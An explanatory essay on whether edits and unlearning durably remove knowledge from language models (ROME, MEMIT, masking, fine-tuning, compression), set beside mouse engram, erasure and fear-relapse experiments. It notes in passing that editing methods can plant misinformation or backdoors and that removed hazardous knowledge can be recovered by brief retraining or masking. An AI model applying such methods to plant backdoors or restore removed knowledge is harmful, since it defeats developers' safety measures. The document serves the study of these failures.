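# Localized and distributed knowledge, and the durability of safety edits to language models

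## What it means to locate, edit and durably remove knowledge

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words "Paris is located in", a competent model assigns a high probability to "France". Training has stored this fact somewhere in the numbers that make up the model, so the model doesn't need to look it up. Model editing means adjusting a small share of those numbers to change one fact or behaviour, and many editing methods begin by searching for where the fact is stored. The idea appeals to people who work on AI safety because a developer who could find dangerous knowledge inside a model could perhaps remove it without affecting anything else.

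Whether editing a model can remove knowledge from it depends on three questions that writers on the subject often treat as one: where the knowledge is stored, where a change to the model will alter it, and whether the alteration lasts. Even for a single fact in one model, the place where it is stored can differ from the place where an edit alters it, and a successful edit may not last.

### How a transformer produces a fact

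Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Paris (subject), "is located in" (relation) and France (object). The subject and relation form the prompt, and the model should supply the object.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model used in much of the editing research, has 28 layers.

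A model's *weights* are numbers set by training that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its *activations* are numbers it computes afresh for each prompt. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, likens the difference to that between a belief someone holds all the time and a belief that is on their mind at the moment. A model processing a recipe still has the fact about Paris in its weights, but probably has nothing about Paris in its activations.

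Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, which move information between positions, so that a head working at the word "in" can bring over information from "Paris". The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on one token position at a time. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector that was already there:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

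Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution from attention and $m$ is the contribution from the MLP layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, but layers affect one another through it, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only such channel across layers and positions. Whatever one layer adds remains available to every later layer unless something cancels it, so information about France may appear at many depths even if a single layer supplied it. Because the prediction depends on the total, a late layer can also outweigh an early one.

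The MLP layer matters most for facts. It contains two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them, and researchers often describe it as a key-value memory. The first matrix produces a pattern of activity (the key), and the second turns that pattern into a vector to add to the stream (the value). In Beckmann's idealised example, the prompt is "Michael Jordan plays", and an attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP layer at that position detects the combination, and its outgoing weights add "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the stream. Another head then carries this information to the last position, where the model uses it. In the simplest version, a single weight holds the association. Real models are messier because they represent far more features than they have neurons, and a feature is usually a direction across many neurons.

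Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed much the same account for facts in general. They hypothesized that when the model processes the word "Paris", MLP layers in the middle of the stack retrieve what it has learned about Paris, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, argue, however, that the related assumption that a fact sits in a few "knowledge neurons" may be too rigid.

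### Located edits and the alternatives

A *located edit* changes a model's weights only at a site chosen because a fact or behaviour was traced there. The standard example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced by Meng and colleagues. They chose the site with causal tracing, which restores individual internal states in a corrupted run to see which ones bring back the right answer. ROME then changes one matrix in one MLP layer so that the key for "Paris" retrieves a different value.

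Suppose the edit should make the model answer "Italy". Hase and colleagues grade such an edit with a rewrite score, the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If an edit meant to make a model place Paris in Italy raises the probability of "Italy" from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is about 0.90. A paraphrase score repeats the calculation with wording such as "Paris is situated in", and a neighbourhood score checks that the model has not also started placing Marseille in Italy. All of these scores measure only the model's output, so they can't show what knowledge remains inside it.

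Fine-tuning, the more familiar way to change a finished model, continues training it on a set of examples. It adjusts either all the weights or, in variants that need less computation, such as LoRA, a small number of added ones. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) distinguish fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a task, from editing, which updates particular facts with little data and computation. The boundary is blurry, since an engineer can also fine-tune a single layer. Whether an edit counts as located depends on why its site was chosen.

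Unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest, and a located edit is one possible way to do this. The examples the model should lose make up the forget set, and those it should keep make up the retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for cases where the resulting model is almost indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Most work called unlearning does not meet that definition, and the looser usage will probably persist, but the strict definition is useful because it describes complete success. Yoon and colleagues also point out that a request to forget can be vague. For example, it may be unclear whether a model that has lost "Paris is the capital of France" should also lose "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France", or whether one that has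 lost bomb-making should also lose the related chemistry.

Such a tool would be useful for safety because it could remove hazardous knowledge, private information memorised from the web, or harmful habits such as producing toxic text. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning of hazardous knowledge on 3,260 four-choice questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity, where ideal removal would lower accuracy to the 25% expected from guessing. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses memorised private information. Developers could instead retrain without the offending data, which is very expensive, or put a filter around the model. But a filter leaves the weights unchanged, as Yoon and colleagues note, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run them without it. A located edit changes the weights themselves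 at low cost, but it is worth much less if the change does not last.

### Four senses of "where"

The claim that a fact "is in layer 5" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

*Representational localization* means that someone can read the knowledge out of a small set of the model's internal units. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A successful probe shows that the information is available in those units, but not whether the model uses it there or whether it is also available elsewhere.

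*Causal localization* means that interfering with a small set of units changes whether the model expresses the knowledge. Damaging the units tests whether they are necessary, and restoring them in a damaged run tests whether they are sufficient.

*Editable localization* means that changing a small region of weights is enough to change a piece of knowledge, preferably without disturbing unrelated facts. To show that a region is special, an experimenter has to try the same method on other regions of similar size, because an edit that succeeds in one region might also succeed in others.

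*Storage location* refers to the weights that changed when the model learned the fact. This is the hardest of the four to establish for an ordinary model, because training changes a huge number of weights at every step and nobody records which changes stored which fact.

All four also depend on the choice of unit. Knowledge that is compact when described as a single direction in the residual stream may be spread over a thousand neurons.

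The senses of localization can each hold at a different layer. In a hypothetical 20-layer model, training has stored the link from Paris to France only in the layer 5 MLP, which adds 4 points to the score for "France" whenever Paris appears. A probe at layer 12 finds "France" because the residual stream still carries what layer 5 added. Representational localization therefore holds at layer 12, although no weight there has anything to do with Paris. An engineer then edits layer 15 to add 9 points to "Italy" whenever the subject is Paris, and the model answers "Italy". Editable localization holds at layer 15, but the link to France is still stored in layer 5, whose weights have not changed.

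Hase and colleagues suspect that something like this happens in real models. They suggest that an edit at one layer can "override" information that other layers have built up, and they summarize the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They hold it tentatively and point out a difficulty with it. Rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, so the point at which information enters the stream should matter.

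### Distributed storage and redundant storage

The word "distributed" is also ambiguous. Suppose the imaginary model answers "France" only when the score for that word reaches 6, and three layers contribute to the score. If each layer adds 2 points, the model needs all three, and damage to any one of them stops the answer. If each adds 6 points, any one layer is enough, and the model still answers "France" after losing the other two. People would call the knowledge distributed in both cases, but a local change breaks it only in the first. In the second, the storage is *redundant*, meaning that several parts each suffice, so a local change leaves working copies behind. Finding that knowledge is distributed therefore does not settle whether a local fix can last.

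The conclusion also depends on the experiment. When storage is redundant, knocking out the layers one at a time doesn't change the answer, so an experimenter might conclude that none of them holds the fact. Restoring them one at a time in a damaged run would suggest that all three do. An edit can also break the answer without removing all the knowledge. If each layer adds 2 points, the two undamaged layers still hold their share, and a little further training might need to replace only the missing part.

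Real models seem to combine the two arrangements. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traced the paths by which models compute an attribute of a subject. A path typically had several necessary steps and often skipped layers, and other paths did the same job. The search was not exhaustive, so there are probably more alternative paths than it found. The experiments reached these paths by intervening in the model, so it is unclear whether a model uses them in a normal run or whether they are leftovers of training. This may not matter much for removing hazardous knowledge, since an attacker could exploit even an unused path.

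Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity with engrams, the lasting physical changes in a brain that hold memories. When they find signs of one memory in many regions, each region could hold a copy of the memory or an indispensable part of it.

### Override and erasure

Changing one layer can alter a model's answer even when the fact has several routes to the output. The imaginary edit at layer 15 suggests how, since it only added support for a different answer. An *override* is an edit of this kind, which outweighs the original knowledge in the output but leaves its stored form in place. *Erasure* is a change after which nobody can recover the original knowledge from the system.

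Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for the difference in edits made with ROME and with MEMIT, a related method that spreads its changes over several layers. A typical edit made the model answer that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. The researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. The mask is a grid of zeros and ones that switches off some of the weights in an edited layer. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, switching off 10% of the layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again in 82% of the unseen cases. Across three models and both methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%.

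A mask can only remove weights, so it is unlikely to have supplied the old facts. The unseen facts involved the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask might have learned a general bias towards typical answers. But the masked model's top prediction also matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of unseen cases, which is unlikely to result from a general bias. Measurements inside two of the models support the same conclusion. In GPT-2 XL, the ROME edit added a signal about 35 times its usual strength. Attention in later layers then gave that signal too much weight, while the behavior of the later MLP layers changed little.

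Unlearning methods that do not locate anything can have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues estimated how strongly each neuron pushed a model towards or away from an answer it was supposed to forget. Erasing the knowledge should have weakened the pushes towards the answer, but most methods mainly increased the pushes away from it, and brief retraining brought back some of the forgotten answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why output tests miss the remaining knowledge. The final stage, which turns internal vectors into words, can be almost insensitive to a piece of knowledge, so hardly any of it shows in the output. The amount in the vectors depends on the rest of the model and stays above zero whatever the final stage does.

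*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes three levels of unlearning: suppressed output, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting, where the model behaves like one that never saw the data. Deeper unlearning can also remove knowledge that was meant to stay. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes a toy network in which two features, A and B, occupy opposite directions along one axis. Training the network to stop reporting B can leave B inside it, but deleting the axis removes A too.

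An override that leaves the old answer somewhere in the weights is often good enough, for example when correcting an outdated fact for ordinary users. The remaining knowledge matters a great deal when the fact is a step in making a pathogen and anyone can download the model.

### What an edit has to survive

*Durability* is how well an edit's effect survives whatever happens to the model afterwards. It is well defined only relative to a particular treatment, and four treatments come up repeatedly.

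The mildest test of an edit is rephrasing the prompt. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes "superficial editing", in which a model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when the prompt changes. In its example, an edited model answers a question about the US president correctly, but reverts when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" is placed before it.

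Further training is a harder test, and companies routinely fine-tune models. Cheng and colleagues found that edits generally decay under further training, though the effect depends on the kind of training. Of 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, 78% worked before fine-tuning, compared with 44% after LoRA and 81% after full fine-tuning. For edits meant to remove knowledge, the corresponding check is a relearning test, which briefly retrains the edited model and measures how much of the lost knowledge returns.

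Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs to run, either by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization) or by setting many weights to zero (pruning). Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that edits to Llama-3 8B deteriorated as compression increased, with the steepest losses when quantization went from 4 bits per weight to 2. Pruning the model and then editing it generally worked better than editing it first.

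Finally, an edit has to survive other edits, because a model usually needs more than one correction. *WilKE* (2024) therefore scores editing methods partly on retention. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT scored 92.5 for effectiveness but 6.6 for retention.

Durability and erasure are related but separate. An override can be durable against rephrasing and still fail after an hour of fine-tuning, and when an edit stops working, the model may give some third answer instead of the old fact. A model's owner would want an edit to fade if an attacker had made it, and Cheng and colleagues point out that attackers can use the same editing methods to plant misinformation or a backdoor.

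## Where animal memories are stored

Researchers were trying to find and remove single memories in brains long before language models existed. They call a stored memory an "engram", a word introduced in 1904 by Richard Semon, an evolutionary zoologist turned memory theorist. As Josselyn and Tonegawa explain in *Memory engrams* (2020), Semon thought that an experience excites a set of cells and leaves lasting physical or chemical changes in them. The changes lie dormant until part of the original situation returns and reactivates the cells. Semon also proposed that everything excited at the same moment becomes linked in one "engram-complex", so a single memory could involve many parts of the brain.

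Semon thought it was hopeless to look for the mechanism with the knowledge of the time, and few of his contemporaries took up his theory. The American psychologist Karl Lashley did much to popularize the word "engram". According to *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, Lashley used it for the location of a memory trace but dismissed Semon's wider ideas.

### Lashley's lesions

Lashley trained rats to run a maze, cut away part of their cortex (the brain's outer layer) and then tested whether they still knew the route. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology* describes one experiment in which 19 rats lost between 14% and 50% of the cortex after learning the way out. If the memory of the route were stored in one fixed place, only the rats that lost that place should have forgotten the route.

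Lashley (1930) reported in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* that amnesia increased with the amount of tissue removed and, within wide limits, did not depend on where the tissue came from. Small lesions had either no effect or a very brief one. Lashley also made long, thin cuts that severed the connections between cortical areas but removed little tissue, and these rarely produced symptoms.

These experiments challenged a theory that compared the brain to a telephone exchange, with each habit running along its own fixed wires from sense organ to muscle. Lashley had other evidence against it. A rat with an injured cerebellum might roll through the maze instead of running, but it still followed the correct path, so the habit could hardly be a fixed chain of movements.

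Lashley drew two principles from this work, as Josselyn (2010) summarizes in *Continuing the search for the engram*. *Equipotentiality* means that cortical areas can substitute for one another in learning. *Mass action* means that performance depends on how much cortex remains, because the cortex tends to act as a whole. Substitution already had some support from human patients. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* recounts that Lashley's colleague Franz had been struck by how well young children regained language after extensive damage to the left side of the brain.

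In 1950 Lashley reviewed 33 years of research in "In Search of the Engram". According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), Lashley concluded that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex. Readers often remember the article as having shown something broader, that memories are everywhere in the brain. Lashley admitted that the search had found little, and wrote of sometimes feeling that "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible".

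A lesion experiment tests whether an animal can still perform a learned task without a particular piece of tissue. If it cannot, the tissue may have stored the memory, or it may have carried signals the animal needed to use a memory stored elsewhere. If the animal still performs well, the tissue was not necessary for the task, but it could still have held a usable copy of the memory.

Lashley's finding that the effect of damage depended on its amount is harder to interpret than either of these. Suppose a rat finds its way by sight, smell and the feel of the floor, and a different patch of cortex stores each kind of information. A small lesion would remove part of one patch and do little harm, while a large lesion anywhere would damage two or three patches and do a lot. Errors would rise with the size of the lesion and hardly depend on its position, even though each patch stored something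 different. Lashley saw part of this problem, and conceded that the amnesia might mean only that the cells for a habit "are widely and uniformly scattered". But rats that learned a habit after brain injury also retained it better the more working tissue they had, and Lashley took this as evidence that memory belongs to the whole mass, though scattered cells would explain that result too.

Josselyn and Tonegawa suspect that Lashley chose the wrong task, since a rat can solve a well-learned maze in several ways. They think he may also have studied the wrong part of the brain. Simpler memories proved easier to locate. For instance, when researchers trained animals to blink at a signal, they traced the basic memory to the cerebellum.

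Surgery also can't isolate the neurons that take part in a memory, whatever task researchers choose. The knife removes every cell in its path, and those neurons are scattered among many others. To test them separately, researchers needed a way to mark them.

### Marking the neurons that learned

The marking method depends on genes that neurons switch on shortly after a burst of activity. Researchers most often use *c-Fos*. By linking it to another gene, they can make neurons that were active at a chosen time produce a protein of their choice. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used this method on mice in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*.

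1. They injected a virus into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, and implanted an optical fibre above it. The virus carried the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light reaches it.
2. They fed the mice doxycycline, a drug that kept the new gene switched off.
3. They stopped the drug for two days. During this window, any infected neuron active enough to switch on *c-Fos* also made channelrhodopsin-2.
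4. They put the mice in a chamber and gave them electric shocks. This procedure is fear conditioning, and a mouse that remembers it will later freeze when it returns to the chamber.
5. They resumed the drug, which closed the window. The marked neurons kept the protein for at least five days.
6. They placed the mice in a different chamber, where nothing bad had ever happened to them, and switched on the light.

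Experimenters can also mark the cells with a protein that inhibits neurons in response to light, which lets them silence those cells during recall. A fluorescent protein makes the cells visible under a microscope without changing how they work. After the mouse recalls the memory, experimenters can stain its brain for fresh *c-Fos* and count how many neurons were active both when the cells were marked and during recall.

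That count matters because a neuron can be active during learning without becoming part of the memory. The window lasts for hours or days, so it also catches neurons that responded to the cage, the food or the other mice. In *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research*, Yip and Gräff (2023) therefore treat *c-Fos* as a marker of only possible engram cells. In most of the studies they review, about 10% to 15% of the marked neurons became active again at recall.

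### Switching a memory on

When Liu and colleagues turned on the light, the mice froze. At first, mice with the virus and fibre on one side of the brain froze only about 15% of the time. Shortening the window to one day, which reduced the number of irrelevant neurons marked, raised this to about 25%, and stimulating both sides of the brain produced about 35%. They describe 35% as almost as high as natural recall, but also say that mice returned to the chamber where they were shocked usually freeze about 60% of the time.

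The control groups make the experiment convincing. One group went through the same procedure without any shocks. The virus marked a similar share of their neurons, but the light did not make them freeze, so stimulating the dentate gyrus is not frightening in itself. In another group, the virus marked neurons while the mice explored a harmless chamber, and the shocks came later in a different one. These mice had a fear memory, but the light activated the neurons marked in the harmless chamber, and the mice didn't freeze either. The two chambers had activated separate sets of neurons that overlapped no more than expected by chance. *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory in hippocampal dentate gyrus* reproduced the main effect in a study of a different question.

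So activity in a small set of dentate neurons is enough to bring back the fear, but Liu and colleagues point out that this does not show the mouse needs those neurons. The neighbouring area CA1 receives its own direct input from the cortex, so a mouse without its dentate engram might still reach the memory by that route. Silencing experiments suggest that the dentate neurons do contribute to ordinary recall. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, cites one in which inhibiting them during a test weakened the fear.

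### Killing the neurons that hold a memory

Three years before Liu's experiment, Jin-Hee Han and others in Sheena Josselyn's laboratory took the opposite approach and destroyed part of an engram in the lateral amygdala, a small region essential for learning to fear a sound. They published the result as *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), and Josselyn describes the reasoning behind it in her later article.

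The researchers influenced which neurons a memory would use. They used a virus to raise the level of CREB, a protein that makes neurons more excitable, in a small fraction of the region's neurons (an earlier rat experiment with similar viruses had reached roughly 15% of them). These neurons seemed to outcompete their neighbours to join the memory. In normal mice, they were three times as likely as their neighbours to show signs of activity after training or testing.

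The virus also made the neurons vulnerable to diphtheria toxin. Mice don't normally have a working receptor for this toxin, but these mice carried a dormant gene for one, which the virus switched on. An injection of toxin at any later time would kill the infected neurons and spare the rest.

After training the mice to associate a tone with a shock, the researchers injected the toxin and played the tone again 2, 5 and 12 days later. The mice froze little each time. In a control group, a virus without the extra CREB marked a similar number of neurons at random, and killing those neurons left the memory strong. The mice that had lost their fear learned it again normally when retrained, so the amygdala still worked.

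Two further controls tested whether timing mattered. When the researchers killed the high-CREB neurons before training, the mice learned normally, presumably because other neurons took their place. When they added CREB only after training and then killed the neurons, the memory survived. The neurons were needed for the memory only if they had been alive and unusually excitable during learning.

This is strong evidence that a small group of neurons can be necessary for a memory. It doesn't show where the memory would have been stored if the experimenters hadn't steered it towards cells they could later kill. The tests also don't fully support the claim of permanent erasure. Twelve days without recovery makes a temporary disruption unlikely, but the researchers tested only whether the tone still frightened the mice. Josselyn acknowledges that the training may have left traces in other amygdala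 neurons or elsewhere in the brain.

### A map of one fear memory

Most engram experiments examine one region at a time, so they can't show how many regions a memory involves. In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed...*, Roy, Park and colleagues (2022) searched almost the whole mouse brain for traces of one memory, the fear of a chamber where the mouse had received two shocks.

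They first counted active neurons. A drug injection made neurons that were active during a period of several hours turn fluorescent. During that period, seven mice stayed in their home cages, ten went through fear conditioning, and nine returned to the chamber a day after conditioning. The researchers then made the brains transparent, scanned them with a sheet of laser light and used software to count the fluorescent neurons in 247 regions.

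In 117 of these regions, both conditioning and recall produced significantly more active neurons than staying in the home cage did. Roy and colleagues ranked these regions with an *engram index*:

$$\text{engram index} = \log_{10}\left(\frac{|\bar{\mu}_{\text{conditioning}} - \bar{\mu}_{\text{home cage}}|}{|\bar{\mu}_{\text{conditioning}} - \bar{\mu}_{\text{recall}}|}\right)$$

Each $\bar{\mu}$ is the average number of active neurons in one group of mice. The index is high when conditioning activates many more neurons than the home cage does and recall activates about as many as conditioning. For example, a region with 100 active neurons in the home cage, 300 during conditioning and 260 during recall scores log(200/40), or about 0.70. If recall activated only 200 neurons, the score would drop to about 0.30. Dividing by the difference between conditioning and recall is meant to screen out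 regions that respond only to the shocks, which are absent at recall.

The index compares only the number of active neurons in different mice, so a region could score well even if learning and recall activated entirely different cells. The exact ranking also deserves some caution, because the denominator is close to zero when the counts for conditioning and recall are nearly equal. A small change in either average can then move a region far up or down the list.

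A second experiment dealt with the first problem. In nine more mice, the researchers marked the neurons active during conditioning, then stained the same brains for neurons active during recall three days later. The overlap was greater than chance in 88 of the 247 regions. The two analyses agreed on about 60% of the regions. This is reasonable support for using the index to find candidate regions, but many regions passed one test and failed the other.

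Roy and colleagues used the light method on 12 regions to test whether each region's neurons can bring the memory back, which neither measurement shows. Each experimental group and each control group had 11 mice. They tried several rates of stimulation because earlier work had found that the right rate differs between regions.

| Region | Did stimulation produce recall? | Rates that worked (pulses per second) |
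|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal area CA1 | Yes | 4 |
| Basolateral amygdala | Yes | 4, 20 |
| Laterodorsal tegmental nucleus (brainstem) | Yes | 12 |
| Anterior hypothalamic nucleus | Yes | 10, 20 |
| Nucleus reuniens (thalamus) | Yes | 4, 8 |
| Ventrolateral orbital cortex | Yes | 8, 20 |
| Anteromedial thalamus | Yes | 4, 10 |
| Periaqueductal gray (midbrain) | Yes | 12, 20 |
| Paraventricular thalamus | Yes | 4 |
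| Primary visual cortex | No | None |
| Whisker area of the touch cortex | No | None |
| Mediodorsal thalamus | No | None |

CA1 and the amygdala were included to confirm that the method worked, since earlier studies had already found engram cells in them. The next seven regions were new for this kind of memory. The visual and touch areas had failed both screening tests, so their failure here was expected. The mediodorsal thalamus had passed the first screen with a low index, but the neurons active during learning and recall did not overlap significantly, and stimulating its neurons had no effect. At least in this case, overlap predicted the result of stimulation better than the index did.

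When the researchers stimulated randomly marked neurons in the regions that had worked, the mice didn't freeze. This suggests that the earlier freezing wasn't simply the result of stimulating regions that control freezing, though some, such as the periaqueductal gray, can drive it directly.

All seven new candidates worked, but they had scored well on both earlier measures, so we can infer little about regions with weaker or conflicting scores. Experiments directly support nine sites on the map, and the rest are likely sites.

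### How the regions work together

Roy and colleagues' next experiments make it doubtful that the brain keeps a separate copy of the memory in each of the nine regions where stimulation brings back fear. After stimulating the engram cells in CA1, they checked 15 other regions and found increased activity in five, including the amygdala and the periaqueductal gray. Stimulating the amygdala's engram cells also activated several other regions. In both cases, the pattern of activity resembled part of what happens in natural recall. Silencing either group of cells when the mouse was back in the original chamber reduced its freezing.

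Stimulating one region therefore tests a whole network. CA1 may be able to start the process without holding everything the mouse needs to complete it.

The researchers then used a drug to excite the marked neurons in several regions of the same mouse at once. Activating CA1 alone produced some freezing. Adding the amygdala increased it, and adding the anteromedial thalamus increased it again, to about the level of natural recall. Adding a fourth region, the nucleus reuniens, made no further difference. Roy and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to how far reactivating engram cells can change behaviour.

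The researchers take the increase as support for Semon's engram complex, which it fits well. But the increase could also have come from the drug exciting more neurons in total. In Liu's experiment, freezing rose when light reached the dentate gyrus on both sides of the brain instead of one, even though this added no new region. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing the effect of exciting neurons spread over three regions with the effect of exciting an equal number in one.

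Silencing studies give a better idea of how much each region matters. Yip and Gräff describe two linked experiments from before Roy's map. The first measured *c-Fos* in 84 regions after recall to find regions whose activity rose and fell together across mice, and it revealed a network with a few highly connected hubs. The second silenced 21 of these regions after training and tested the mice ten days later. Silencing hubs, such as CA1 and the nucleus reuniens, impaired recall the most. This is hard to reconcile with the simple form of equipotentiality, because the effect depended on which region was silenced.

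Roy and colleagues call their map partial. They left out the medulla, at the base of the brain, because their software couldn't outline it reliably. The method can't detect engrams in neurons that don't express *c-Fos*, and the index misses silent engrams, whose cells are no longer activated by natural cues. All the mice were male, and the map covers a single kind of memory within a few days of learning. Some of the 117 regions might take part in remembering any place, and Roy and colleagues propose testing this in future work by adding a comparison with mice that remember a chamber where nothing unpleasant happened.

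Still, the general view of memory as a network has wide support. *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders*, a review from October 2026, also describes learning and memory as depending on coordinated groups of neurons in many regions.

### Sparse within a region, spread across many

These results can look contradictory. Liu and colleagues reported that only 2% to 4% of dentate neurons are active in any one setting, and Han's group eliminated a fear by killing a small fraction of the neurons in one small region. Yet Roy and colleagues found signs of a single memory in about a hundred regions.

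One figure is the share of a region's neurons that take part in a memory, and the other is the number of regions that contain such neurons. A memory could use only 3% of the neurons in each of 50 regions and still be spread across much of the brain. This arrangement would also have frustrated Lashley, because removing a tenth of the cortex would destroy some of the memory's neurons and leave the rest in place.

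Connections between neurons explain how activating a few of them can trigger a whole memory. Donald Hebb, a student of Lashley, proposed that neurons active at the same time strengthen their links. Activity in some of them can later spread to the others, and losing a few weakens the memory without destroying it. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* applies similar reasoning to Liu's experiment. The dentate neurons probably represent the chamber, and stimulating them may activate amygdala neurons that link the chamber with the shock. A later experiment that Josselyn and Tonegawa describe fits this account, in which the dentate neurons depend on their connections to other neurons. Researchers silenced CA1, which lies downstream of the dentate gyrus, during training, and stimulating the marked dentate neurons afterwards did not cause freezing.

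Hebb's idea that losses do gradual damage and Han's result, in which losing a few neurons removed the fear almost completely, can both hold if different brain regions contribute different things to a memory. Roy and colleagues discuss the possibility that the hippocampus mainly supplies the context, the amygdala supplies the emotional value of the experience, and parts of the cortex help with navigation or control retrieval. Such a memory could have several routes through the hippocampus and still depend heavily on a small group of cells in the amygdala.

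On that account, Han's mice may have kept much of what they had learned. They might have still recognized the tone but no longer feared it, and a test that measures only freezing can't distinguish this from forgetting the tone altogether. Researchers can look for such remnants by stimulating engram cells in other regions, but when Han's group did its work in 2009, nobody had yet shown that stimulating such cells could bring back a memory.

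## Animal memories that return after seeming to be erased

A mouse that stops freezing may have lost a fear memory or only stopped expressing it, so researchers run further tests. They test the animal again after a few weeks, in a different place, or after a reminder, or they stimulate the neurons that were active when it learned. Many memories that seemed lost have come back in at least one of these tests.

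### Extinction and relapse

The standard way to reduce a learned fear is extinction. The animal meets the tone or the chamber repeatedly without a shock until it stops reacting. Exposure therapy for phobias and post-traumatic stress disorder works on the same principle, and patients often relapse. *Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory*, a 2024 review, lists four forms of relapse that researchers can reproduce in animals:

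- *Spontaneous recovery*: the fear returns with the passage of time.
- *Renewal*: the fear returns when the animal meets the tone outside the place where extinction happened.
- *Reinstatement*: a shock on its own brings back the fear of the tone.
- *Reacquisition*: the tone and the shock occur together again.

Spontaneous recovery and renewal are the most informative because in both cases the animal gets no new reason to connect the tone with a shock, so whatever makes it afraid again must have survived extinction.

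In *Distinct hippocampal engrams control extinction and relapse of fear memory*, Lacagnina, Brockway and colleagues (2019) looked for the surviving memory in the dentate gyrus of mice. They marked the neurons active while mice learned to fear a chamber and, separately, those active during extinction. Extinction made the fear neurons less likely to become active again and activated a second set of neurons. The researchers then used light to switch each set off or on.

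| Marked neurons | Effect of silencing them | Effect of stimulating them |
|---|---|---|
| Active during fear training | Less spontaneous recovery | More fear |
| Active during extinction | More fear after extinction | Less fear and no spontaneous recovery |

The fear neurons had gone quiet, but relapse still depended on them, so they must have kept something that extinction did not remove. It is less clear what keeps them quiet, though the fear memory survives under both proposed explanations. Lacagnina and colleagues think the extinction neurons suppress them. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* raises the possibility that the prefrontal cortex silences the fear neurons first, and that the extinction neurons appear afterwards, as the animal registers that the place has become safe.

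A later experiment from the same laboratory tested how far this quieting extends across the hippocampus. In *Extinction training suppresses activity of fear memory ensembles across the hippocampus*, Zuniga, Han and colleagues (2024) gave six mice ten daily five-minute visits to the chamber where they had received shocks, and left six others in their home cages. Three days later, all twelve mice went back to the chamber. The two groups had similar numbers of active neurons in the dentate gyrus, but in the extinction group fewer of these had been marked during the original training. The same pattern appeared in dorsal CA1 but not in ventral CA1. The CA1 comparison included only nine mice, so it could have missed a modest effect in ventral CA1. If there is no effect there, part of the fear memory's network stays active in an animal that shows much less fear.

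Hassell, Arellano Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear*, produced a relapse directly. While training rats with a tone and shocks, they marked hippocampal neurons with a receptor that lets a drug excite them. They then played the tone 45 times without a shock in a different chamber. A day later, seven rats that received the drug froze more at the tone than nine that received an inactive injection (p = 0.036). Eight other rats, whose neurons had been marked in a chamber without shocks, showed no such relapse when given the drug. The drug made no difference to freezing during the ten minutes before the first tone, so exciting the marked neurons seems to have made the tone frightening again rather than simply making the rats freeze.

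Another experiment by Hassell and colleagues suggests that relapse can depend on a related memory. Silencing the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus, normally brings an extinguished fear back. During training, they gave some rats a drug that prevented them from learning to fear the chamber but left their fear of the tone intact. After extinction, silencing the nucleus reuniens caused a relapse in the ordinary rats but not in these. The fear of the tone apparently needed the memory of the chamber in order to return, so extinction was more durable in rats that lacked that memory.

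### Changes to the original memory

Most of these results fit the view that extinction adds a safety memory and leaves the fear memory in place, but research on older fears complicates this. Ossama Khalaf and others in Johannes Gräff's laboratory marked dentate neurons that were active when mice recalled a month-old fear, then extinguished the fear. They concluded in *Reactivation of recall-induced neurons contributes to remote fear memory attenuation* (2018) that the original memory trace contributes to the reduction in fear.

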